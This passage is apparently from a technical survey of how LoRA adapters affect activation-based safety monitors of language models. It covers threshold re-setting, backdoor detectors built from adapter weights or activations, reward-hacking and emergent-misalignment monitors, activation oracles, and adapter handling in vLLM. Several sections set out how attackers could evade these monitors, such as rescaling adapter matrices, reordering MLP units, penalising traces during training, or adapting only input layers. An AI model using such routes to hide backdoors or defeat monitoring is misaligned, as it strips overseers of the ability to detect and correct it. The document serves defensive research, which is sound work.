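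In this example, the change in the mean alone would give a G of 3.7, and the wider spread accounts for the rest. Real updates also change both the mean and the spread. In 63 comparisons at several layers, the mean and standard deviation together reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the mean alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the mean and standard deviation together were that accurate in 17, and the mean alone in 9.

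The table compares four checks on 156 pairs of a public update and a layer. The AUROC rule comes from Duan's criteria and flags a probe if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the distribution of benign scores has changed in any way.

| Check | Failed thresholds flagged | Sound thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
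| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting false alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

On the LoRA runs, the estimated-rate check flagged 95.9% of failed thresholds and passed 98.8% of sound ones, whereas the AUROC rule flagged 4.3% of the failures. But after the researchers removed the prompts that had leaked into HH-harmless, the check's pass rate for sound thresholds on the safety runs dropped to 78.4%, for reasons they couldn't identify.

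With a thousand stored prompts, counting those above the threshold works about as well as estimating the rate from the mean and standard deviation, and it is easier to explain. The estimate is more useful with a small set. With 200 benign prompts, only about two would lie above a 1% threshold, too few for a reliable count, whereas all 200 contribute to the mean and standard deviation. At that size, the estimated-rate check separated failed thresholds from sound ones better than counting did.

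All these checks assume an honest update, made by someone who isn't trying to defeat the monitor.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, an engineer can keep the probe and choose a new threshold. For a 1% target, the engineer runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the adapted model and sets the threshold so that ten score at or above it. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

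Any single reset of the threshold is less exact than that average. With 1,000 prompts, the resulting alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so a threshold meant for 1% will often give anything from 0.4% to 1.6%. Using 5,000 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14 points.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In the comparison with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the new one. The rate rose under the old threshold because the probe was flagging more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. In most of the other comparisons, detection after the re-set was close to its original level or higher.

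How much a new threshold helps depends on how the update changed the scores. In Varshney's artificial data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker relative to the noise. To tell these cases apart, Varshney recommends fitting a line to a plot of new scores against old scores for the same prompts. A uniform shift gives a slope of 1 and a nonzero intercept, while a weaker signal gives a lower slope or more scatter.

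The stored prompts also need to resemble the benign prompts that the monitor will receive. This may be difficult because a new adapter often comes with a new group of users. A threshold set on general questions might be wrong for a legal assistant even if the adapter changed nothing.

Recent traffic could serve as a substitute, but nobody knows how much of it is harmful. One repair that Shire and Kim tested sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the share of flagged traffic stayed fixed, so the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold too high. On the Aegis prompts, detection fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

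Another repair keeps the threshold but recalculates the mean and standard deviation used to standardise each activation value. Recalculating them on the original training prompts, half of them harmful, gave a false-positive rate of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With traffic that was 99% benign, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on the Aegis prompts. The probe was trained on data centred midway between benign and harmful prompts, so centring on mostly benign traffic makes benign prompts look more harmful than they are.

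### Realignment and the threshold

Realignment, which maps the adapted model's activations back to the base model's space, can preserve a probe's AUROC and still miss the target false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fitted the maps to the stored benign prompts for the nine LoRA runs. AUROC stayed above Duan's limits in every run, but the false-positive rate missed the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine runs with ridge regression and in three with a rotation.

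The two measures can diverge because a map that fits well on average may still misplace the few highest benign scores, which determine the false-positive rate. Ridge regression also tends to pull its predictions toward the average. If realignment multiplied every score in the made-up example by 0.8, the order of the scores wouldn't change, so AUROC would remain 0.983, but the false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.18% and detection from 75% to about 54%.

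It is unclear whether this shrinkage explains the measured errors. Shire and Kim predicted how much each kind of map would change the spread of the scores, but their prediction was wrong. Either way, an engineer who realigns a probe needs to measure the false-positive rate again and probably choose a new threshold.

### Why the two studies disagree about AUROC

Duan found that LoRA lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Shire and Kim found almost no losses of that size and say the difference is unexplained. Bakker and Louizos provide some support for Duan, since their standard probes lost more than 0.05 on average under LoRA. However, they followed Duan's set-up closely, so the results could agree because the methods were similar.

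| | Duan | Shire and Kim, LoRA runs | Evidence that this explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average over all tokens of the raw prompt | Some, from other updates |
| Layer | Six fixed depths | Layer with the best AUROC on the base model | Little effect |
| Regularisation | Not reported | Strong | Some, from other updates |
| Training prompts per probe | About 600 at most | 3,200 | Untested |
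| Concept | Four, including privacy | Harmfulness | Accounts for part |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B v0.1, not instruction-tuned | Untested |

The choice of tokens is a plausible cause. The model prepares to answer at the last position, so training on answers may change that position more than the rest of the prompt. Shire and Kim repeated nine of their public comparisons with probes on the last position. The largest AUROC loss grew to 0.048, in a comparison where averaging over tokens had shown a gain of 0.003. The thresholds also failed in the opposite direction, with the false-positive rate falling by at least half in three comparisons and doubling in none. But these probes also used newly selected layers and regularisation, and nobody has repeated the test on the LoRA runs.

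Layer selection seems to matter less. Drops in AUROC were larger away from the selected layer, reaching 0.106 in one public comparison. But the AUROC rule still flagged few probes when Shire and Kim included every layer they had tested, so choosing the best layer can't be the main reason for their low failure rate.

Regularisation penalises large probe weights, which discourages a probe from depending on small, fragile differences between activations. Shire and Kim chose a penalty hundreds of times stronger than their software's default. With the default, their largest AUROC loss at any layer rose from 0.106 to 0.157, but they don't report how often smaller losses occurred. The number of training prompts could also matter, because with about 600 examples and several thousand activation values, a linear probe can separate its training data perfectly in many ways, some of which may be fragile.

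Privacy probes produced 360 of Duan's 768 large AUROC losses, and Shire and Kim had no comparable monitor. This accounts for some of the gap, but Duan's harmfulness probes also lost at least 0.05 AUROC in about half of the adapter tests.

Training length is a less likely explanation. Duan doesn't report it, but Shire and Kim's thresholds were furthest off after the shortest training, and Bakker and Louizos found large AUROC losses with only 256 examples. The model itself could matter more, because an adapter may act differently on a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Testing both kinds of probe on the same adapters would separate the effect of the probe from that of the model, but none of these studies did so.

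## Monitors built from the adapter or from adapted models

Engineers fit a frozen monitor before the adapter exists, so they can't design it around what the adapter changes. They can instead build a monitor from the adapter's weights, or train one on the activations of adapted models. Much of the research on these alternatives concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoored adapter behaves normally until a secret trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the prompt, and then does something the attacker chose. Anyone who downloads an adapter from a public repository risks getting a backdoored one, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger.

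### Activation spikes in the bottleneck

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for triggers in the bottleneck activations Ax. A trigger usually occupies only a few tokens, so they expect it to cause a large bottleneck activation at those tokens and little elsewhere. At each insertion site, they measure the magnitude of this activation at every prompt token. If M is the largest magnitude and ā is the average, the site's spike score is

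s = M · ln(1 + M/ā).

Four tokens that all have magnitude 1 give a score of 0.69. Raising all four to 5 gives 3.47, but raising only the last one to 5 gives 6.26, because the score increases with both the size and the concentration of the magnitudes.

Preparing the monitor takes about 12 seconds per adapter. It requires 40 ordinary prompts, with no labels and no examples of triggers.

1. Compute the spike score of each prompt at every insertion site, and then each site's mean and standard deviation.
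2. Keep the 5% of sites with the smallest standard deviations. For an adapter on all seven linear layers of 32 blocks, this leaves about 11 of 224 sites.
3. For each prompt, express the score at each remaining site as a number of standard deviations above that site's mean, and average these numbers.
4. Set the threshold at the median of the 40 averages plus 4.45 times their median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.

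In deployment, the monitor rejects any prompt whose average exceeds the threshold, before the model starts to answer.

Obidov and colleagues tested this on 75 backdoored adapters, covering five model families, five kinds of trigger attack and three target behaviours. The monitor rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and 3.41% of an equal number of clean ones. ONION, a text filter that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts and 5.61% of the clean ones. Some of the clean prompts were harmful requests without a trigger. The monitor is meant to let these through, so it can't replace a monitor for harmful requests.

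If clean scores were normally distributed, the threshold would reject about 0.13% of them, as intended. The actual false-positive rate was about 25 times as high. Forty prompts are too few to show how high clean scores can go. The sites were also chosen because they varied least on those same prompts, so they probably look steadier than they are. Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.3%.

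The next table shows that the choice of sites matters a great deal. Its last two columns are for monitors that read the adapter's output, after B, instead of the bottleneck.

| Sites monitored | Bottleneck: triggered rejected | Bottleneck: clean rejected | Output: triggered rejected | Output: clean rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% that vary least | 98.5% | 3.4% | 92.3% | 3.4% |
| Random 5% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 47.6% | 1.5% |
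| First adapted block | 48.2% | 1.1% | 40.4% | 1.2% |
| Last adapted block | 12.4% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| All | 81.2% | 2.3% | 75.2% | 2.3% |

The selected sites also produced the most false alarms, so part of their advantage may come from a looser operating point. Comparing the sites at equal false-positive rates would show how large the advantage is, though it is unlikely to disappear.

An attacker could exploit the selection rule. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged but makes every spike score at that site, and their standard deviation, ten times larger. The attacker could therefore push the sites that respond to the trigger out of the monitored 5% without retraining the adapter or weakening the backdoor. Dividing each site's standard deviation by its mean before ranking would cancel this simple rescaling. Reading the adapter's output, BAx, protects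 more completely because the output doesn't depend on how the attacker divides the update between A and B, but that version caught fewer triggers. Obidov and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, though they mention that an attacker might penalise spikes during training.

The monitor needs an unmerged adapter because merging removes the bottleneck. On a merged model, an engineer with a copy of the base weights could still reproduce the output version of the monitor by computing the length of ΔWx, which is proportional to the length of BAx. Obidov and colleagues did not try this, and it would require an extra matrix multiplication for each monitored site.

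All the evidence comes from particular words or phrases that researchers planted as triggers. If an adapter made the model slightly less honest on every prompt, the 40 calibration prompts would show the same effect as later ones, so no prompt would stand out.

### Rank-1 adapters as features

A high spike score means that the adapter is unusually active, but it doesn't show what the adapter is responding to. This is easier to find out at rank 1, where each bottleneck activation is a single number that always measures the same direction, although its scale and sign are arbitrary. In a larger bottleneck, the individual numbers have no fixed meaning.

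Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for all seven linear layers in each of the 64 blocks of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On three benchmarks, the adapter achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. For each token, it produces one number per adapted layer, 448 in total, which Ward and colleagues treated as features.

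For each number, they collected the 64 passages where it was most active and asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common. It rated 22% of the numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same as for neurons in the base model's MLPs. One number was active on the word "Wait", which often marks the point where the model reconsiders its reasoning. They then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers. Of its roughly 2,000 working features, 62% had one clear meaning and another 22% had a broad but consistent one.

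These rates measure how easily a language model can describe a feature, and Ward and colleagues did not test whether any feature works as a monitor. They also could not show conclusively that the directions control the model's behaviour, because steering along them had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation. The approach suits only developers who train their own adapters, since the adapter must be rank 1 from the start, which may reduce performance.

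### Directions taken from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output side of the adapter. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights of each attention output projection and each MLP down projection, the two layers that write to the residual stream. They then take the singular value decomposition of each difference, ΔW = USVᵀ, and keep the first 20 columns of U, which are the strongest output directions. This gives 40 directions per block.

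The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each direction and each token's residual stream after the block. It first runs on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It then flags any conversation in which a token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01. Because the directions come from the difference in weights, the method works on a merged model, but it requires the original base weights.

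Tracking so many directions could easily cause false alarms. If n − 1 conversations have set the range for one direction, the next has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three blocks, so a 32-block model has 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is 5.2%. The measured rates for LoRA backdoors were much lower, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because the same unusual conversations set the extremes for many directions.

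| Trigger in the LoRA backdoor | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Several words, all required (CTBA) | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Phrase (Sleeper) | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Phrase (VPI) | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Any of several (MTBA) | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |

The rate in the last row is well below the 93% to 100% that the paper's introduction reports for all nine set-ups. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These are common in ordinary conversations, so calibration had already widened the ranges to include them. When they trained a new adapter with rare triggers, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts, rising to 70% by the end of the answer. That is still below 93%, so common trigger words explain only part of the weak result.

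The false-positive rates are about a tenth of the rate for spike scores, but Zhong and Raghunathan used over a thousand times as many calibration conversations. The two studies also used different benign test data, and neither compared its monitor with the other's. Calibrating on live traffic adds the risk that a single triggered conversation could widen the ranges enough to hide later ones.

A more basic limit is where the adapter is placed. If it modifies only the query and value layers, which is PEFT's default for many models, the output and down projections don't change, so ΔW is zero in every layer the method examines and there are no directions to monitor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) demonstrated this by fine-tuning only the layers that read from the residual stream, which hid backdoors from their weight-based methods.

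For such layers, Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the columns of V, the input directions, instead. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its activation matched these directions. The trigger ranked first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. So the method detected a token the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that token led to bad behaviour.

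They found a similar problem on the output side. They converted each column of U into a list of the words it makes more likely. Their best version put a word that identifies the backdoor's behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests. But for a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as high in a control adapter that always refused. A flag from a weight-difference monitor may likewise mean only that a prompt resembles the adapter's training data. Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on ordinary conversations can't rule this out, because few of those conversations would resemble the training data.

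An attacker can evade these methods more easily by supplying a merged model. Reordering an MLP's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in nearly every direction. A low-rank adapter can't change the weights in that many directions, so a provider that receives the adapter separately and merges it can avoid this attack by computing the directions from the adapter file. The reordering would also be easy to notice because it makes the weight difference unusually large.

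A reliable trace of a backdoor in the weights may not be what makes the backdoor work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered a trigger token from the early layers of small fine-tuned models in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after those layers were restored to their base values. A monitor can still use a trace that only accompanies the backdoor, but an attacker can remove that trace without disabling the backdoor. When Khilar added a penalty on the trace during training, the recovery method failed on all eight models, while the backdoors still worked every time.

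Other tools use the weights to judge an entire adapter before deployment. For example, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) classifies adapters as benign or poisoned without running the model. Khilar cites results in which the AUROC of this approach fell from 1.00 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) mentions an audit whose weight signal responds to any low-rank edit. Every LoRA update is a low-rank edit, so that signal alone can't distinguish a harmful adapter from a harmless one.

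### Classifiers trained on adapted models

Engineers can train a classifier on activations from several adapted models instead of analysing weights. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. For each of three models, they trained a benign adapter on general instructions and a "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking. They trained SAEs on residual-stream activations from both adapters in the last four blocks, then trained a linear classifier on the SAE features to tell the two adapters apart. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over all tokens and blocks, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

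Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The table compares the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are reward hacks) and recall (the share of reward hacks that the monitor flags), and a perfect score is 1.

| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
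|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These scores suggest that the monitor works on adapters it was not trained on, but the training labels make this uncertain. Tokens were labeled by which adapter was active, so every token in an honest sentence from the hack adapter still counted as reward hacking. The classifier could have learned any consistent difference between the two adapters, including tone or formatting. The mixtures don't rule this out because they contain the same two datasets. The monitor's average probability rose with the share of reward-hacking data, which would happen whether it detected reward hacking or similarity to the hack adapter.

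The F1 scores don't show how much better the monitor did than flagging every answer, because Wilhelm and colleagues don't report what share of an adapter's answers are reward hacks. If that share is p, flagging every answer gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so the F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.87 at p = 0.77. A stronger test would check whether the monitor separates hacked from honest answers by the same adapter, and whether it still works on reward hacks from a different dataset.

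Labels based on behaviour avoid part of this problem. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used them to check adapters for emergent misalignment during training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their monitor evaluates a whole adapter at one stage of training rather than individual prompts.

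Nghiem and colleagues found directions in the base model for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing activations under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. Every ten training steps, they ran the adapted model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last prompt token in one chosen layer, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. They trained a regression model to predict from these seven numbers how often the adapted model would give misaligned answers, using GPT-4o's judgements of its actual behaviour as training data. They counted a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) as dangerous if more than 6% of answers were misaligned.

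They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three datasets it had not been trained on, using four models with rank-16 adapters on the query and value layers. The table compares it with simpler measures of how much the adapter has changed the model.

| Input to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
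| Length of the average activation difference | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the whole LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a control that the reward-hacking study lacks. They trained pairs of adapters on the same prompts about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and one with safe answers. The safe adapters moved the activations 72% as much as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so it was responding to more than the size of the change or the topic.

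The monitor did not transfer as well beyond the conditions it was trained for. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all examples of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, but when they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without retraining and 16.4% after retraining on that model. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned. It gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised its first alarm before behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four.

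### Monitors that are themselves adapters

A monitor can also be a LoRA adapter. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with an adapter trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor could ask it, for instance, whether that model is keeping a secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tests whether an oracle works better if it is trained on the adapted model it will later examine.

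The researchers used adapters to teach copies of Qwen3-8B a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", which the model could hint at but not say. They recorded the residual stream at block 18 while each model answered and fed it into the oracle, which had to name the word. The table shows the results for models that were trained only on the secret-word game and that would give hints.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
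|---|---|---|
| The base model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on the matching adapted model made the oracle much worse. The failure was specific to the secret word. When Bersia and Gaintseva taught one model both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" models had trouble naming only "leaf", and those trained on "moon" models had trouble naming only "moon". Linear probes could still identify the word from activations inside the oracle far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's adapter from blocks 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word. The information had therefore reached the oracle, but its adapter had kept it out of the answer.

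One plausible explanation is that a trace of the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training data, but the training questions were general and didn't ask about it, so the oracle could have learned to ignore it. Training an ordinary probe with labels for the thing it must detect would not reward ignoring that signal. The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret. Even so, the result means engineers can't treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it is absent from the activations.

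An oracle's adapter doesn't alter the computation it examines, provided the software runs the oracle separately from the monitored model. The monitored model first runs with its own adapter, and the oracle then runs with a different one on the recorded activations. This requires at least one extra forward pass. Activating both adapters in a single pass would avoid the extra pass, but the oracle's adapter would then change both the activations it was supposed to read and the answer that users receive.

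Some monitors combine adapters deliberately. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes earlier work in which an additional adapter makes a fine-tuned model report how its own weights have changed, including any behaviour behind a trigger. The reporting model therefore contains two sets of weight changes, and the second can interact with the first. If the report doesn't mention a trigger, there may be none, the reporting adapter may not have learned to mention it, or the reporting adapter may have suppressed it. The auditor can test for suppression by planting a known trigger in a similar adapter and checking whether it still works with the reporting adapter switched on.

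## How serving software applies adapters, and cases where instruments missed them

Most of the experiments above ran one adapted model at a time in research code. A provider with many customers usually keeps one copy of the base model in memory and applies a different adapter to each request, so a monitor may receive activations from several adapted models in a single forward pass.

### Many adapters in one batch

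In the open-source server vLLM, a client selects an adapter by giving the adapter's name in place of a model's name, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*. The server processes the request alongside others that use the base model or different adapters. Each forward pass handles the tokens of several requests as rows of one matrix.

Suppose a probe's threshold is 6.5 on the base model. A legal adapter raises every score by 3, so its threshold should be 9.5. A coding adapter raises every score by 1. Three requests share a forward pass, and each has a highest score of 8.

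| Rows | Adapter | Correct threshold | Highest score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Legal | 9.5 | 8 | No |
| 4–5 | None | 6.5 | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | Coding | 7.5 | 8 | Yes |

A monitor that used the base threshold for every row would raise a false alarm on the legal request. If it swapped the labels of the first two requests, it would also miss the one that should trigger an alarm.

The monitor therefore needs a reliable label for each row's adapter. The adapter's position in GPU memory is unreliable because vLLM has a limited number of slots for active adapters and can evict the least recently used one to make room. Slot 2 might hold the legal adapter now and the coding adapter a minute later. The adapter's name is also unreliable because the option `load_inplace` lets the server replace an adapter's weights and keep its name. This is common in reinforcement learning, where the weights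 change continually. A threshold stored under that name would still apply after the replacement, even though nobody had tested the new weights. A hash of the adapter file, a short code computed from its contents, is a safer label because it changes whenever the weights do.

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes two common optimisations that also affect which tokens a monitor receives. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt across several passes, so the last row of a request in one pass may come from the middle of its prompt. Prefix caching stores the keys and values of earlier prompts and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. The model doesn't run on those tokens again, so a hook receives no activations for them. If 900 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens are in the cache, a monitor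 that averages over the prompt averages only the last 100.

By default, vLLM includes the adapter's ID in the label of each cached block of tokens, so one adapter can't reuse another's keys and values. An operator who replaces an adapter in place should check that the server also discards the old cache. Otherwise, the new adapter could use keys and values computed with the old one.

The server may also apply only part of an adapter. The option `--lora-target-modules` restricts adapters to certain layers, for example to improve speed. If an operator allows only the output projection, an adapter that its developer validated on all seven linear layers loses the other six updates in each block. Layer names also differ, because vLLM computes queries, keys and values in one combined layer, `qkv_proj`, so a hook configured for PEFT's `q_proj` has nothing to attach to.

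### Adapters that start partway through a prompt

Switching adapters mid-conversation is slow because each new adapter has to recompute the keys and values for the whole text. Activated LoRA avoids this by changing the query, key and value layers only from a chosen point onward. The developer trains the adapter with an invocation sequence, a short series of tokens that switches it on. Earlier tokens use the base weights, so the adapter can reuse the base model's cached keys and values. In Li and colleagues' tests, Activated LoRA produced a 16-token answer up to 58 times faster than ordinary LoRA. Its adapters need a higher rank than ordinary ones for the same task.

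In a small example, each token's value in a layer is a single number, and each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. An adapter adds 3 to each value it acts on. The prompt has three ordinary tokens and one invocation token, and the model then generates a fifth token.

| Token | Base value | Base output | Output with ordinary LoRA | Output with activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
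| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 (invocation) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| 5 (generated) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |

At token 4, the activated adapter gives (2 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.75. The change from the base output is 0.75 instead of 3, because three of the four values still come from the base model. Averaged over the prompt, the change is 0.19 with activated LoRA and 3 with ordinary LoRA. A threshold chosen for an ordinary adapter may therefore be wrong for an activated one, even if both learned the same task.

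In a real model, tokens before the invocation point have base activations at every depth, because they attend only to tokens the adapter has not changed. The adapter has no effect on these tokens for a frozen monitor to miss, so the monitor keeps its exact calibration there. To detect the adapter's effect, the monitor has to read the invocation sequence or later tokens.

In Li and colleagues' version of vLLM, each query, key and value layer computes the base output, keeps a copy, and adds the adapter's contribution for every token it processes. A mask then restores the base output for tokens before the invocation point. A hook on the adapter's bottleneck could therefore record activity on those earlier tokens even though the layer later discards it, while a hook on the layer's final output would not.

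The same text can also have two sets of activations. When the base model resumes after an activated adapter has generated text, it must process that text again with its own weights. A log that keeps one activation per token would overwrite one set with the other.

Li and colleagues list safety checks and hallucination detection among the uses of activated adapters. Such a checker can process a conversation generated by the base model with little extra computation because it reuses the cached keys and values. If the conversation was generated with an ordinary adapter, the cached keys and values differ from the base model's, so the server has to process the conversation again before the checker can run. The checker then uses the keys and values that the base model computes from the text, and has no access to the internal state of the model that generated it.

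### Rounding in merged weights

Merging an adapter leaves the residual stream unchanged in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights at limited precision. Many developers release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. A base weight is already one of these numbers, so if the adapter adds less than half that gap, about 0.00006, the result rounds back to the original weight.

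Some real updates are this small. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured the total norm of several public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in ΔW. Among the four that they accepted for their experiments, the norms ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. The query and value layers of this model hold about 671 million weights. Spread evenly over them, a norm of 1.07 changes a typical weight by

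1.07 / √671,000,000 ≈ 0.00004.

Merging would erase that change in a weight of 0.02. In a weight of 0.005, where the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is about 0.00003, the change would round to 0.00003. The adapter with a norm of 16.62 would change a typical weight by roughly 0.0006, or five times the gap at 0.02, so most of its update would survive. A runtime adapter avoids this loss because the server stores A and B separately. Merging in float16 or a 32-bit format reduces the loss. Near 0.02, the gaps in float16 are one-eighth as wide as those in bfloat16.

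The gaps are far wider with 4-bit weights. Sixteen evenly spaced levels between −0.06 and 0.06 are 0.008 apart. If an engineer merges an adapter into weights already on those levels and then rounds to the same levels again, every change below 0.004 vanishes, which would erase most of both adapters above. Merging into the original 16-bit weights and then quantizing works better. The original weights lie anywhere between two levels, so a change of 0.0006 moves about 8% of them to the next level, and the average change is roughly right. Real 4-bit formats have uneven levels and rescale them for each group of weights, but the order of merging and quantizing still matters.

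QLoRA complicates this choice because it trains the adapter on top of quantized base weights. Merging the adapter into the original 16-bit weights pairs it with a slightly different base from the one used in training. An engineer can instead expand the quantized weights to 16 bits, merge the adapter into them and leave the result at 16 bits, but this gives up the memory that quantization saved.

There are few measurements of how this rounding affects monitors. Duan found that merging hardly changed AUROC, but that result doesn't cover merging into 4-bit weights or show whether a monitor's threshold would still work after merging. A user in the vLLM forum thread *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM* reported worse performance after merging and suspected rounding, among other causes, but gave no figures.

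### What monitoring tools read

Several tools read activations from a running model. They differ in what they expose and in how they handle adapters.

vLLM-Lens is a plugin that copies the residual stream at chosen blocks while vLLM runs. Cooney, in *vLLM-lens*, explains how it separates requests that share a batch. vLLM keeps a list of the rows where each request begins and another of the requests' IDs, and the plugin uses both to cut the matrix into the right pieces. These lists identify the request but not its adapter, so a monitor with separate thresholds still has to look up which adapter the request named.

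According to the documentation, the plugin's connection to Inspect, a framework for testing models, supports LoRA. In its example, a request runs an activation oracle by naming the oracle's adapter and supplying a recorded activation. The adapter applies only to that request, so it doesn't change the answers to other requests in the batch.

vLLM-Hook offers a different selection. The README for IBM's *vLLM.hook* lists attention patterns, attention heads and activations, and includes a safety guardrail based on attention. An attention reading could be useful for adapters on the query and key layers. The README does not mention adapters, however, so a user would have to test whether the plugin reads queries and keys before or after the adapter's contribution.

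Cooney recommends two research libraries, nnsight and TransformerLens, to users who need more flexibility. nnsight gives access to the modules of an ordinary PyTorch model. On a PEFT model, the user must choose between an adapter's wrapper and the base layer inside it, as with a handwritten hook. TransformerLens traditionally copies a model's weights into its own version of the architecture. That version has no separate adapter path, so users generally merge the adapter first and can't read its bottleneck. Both libraries can read many more points than vLLM-Lens, so users also have more ways to choose the wrong one.

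### Adapters that differ from their labels

There are few public reports of instrument failures. The cases below come from research experiments, software documentation and user reports. None involves a safety monitor that missed an adapter in production, but each corresponds directly to a failure that could occur in monitoring.

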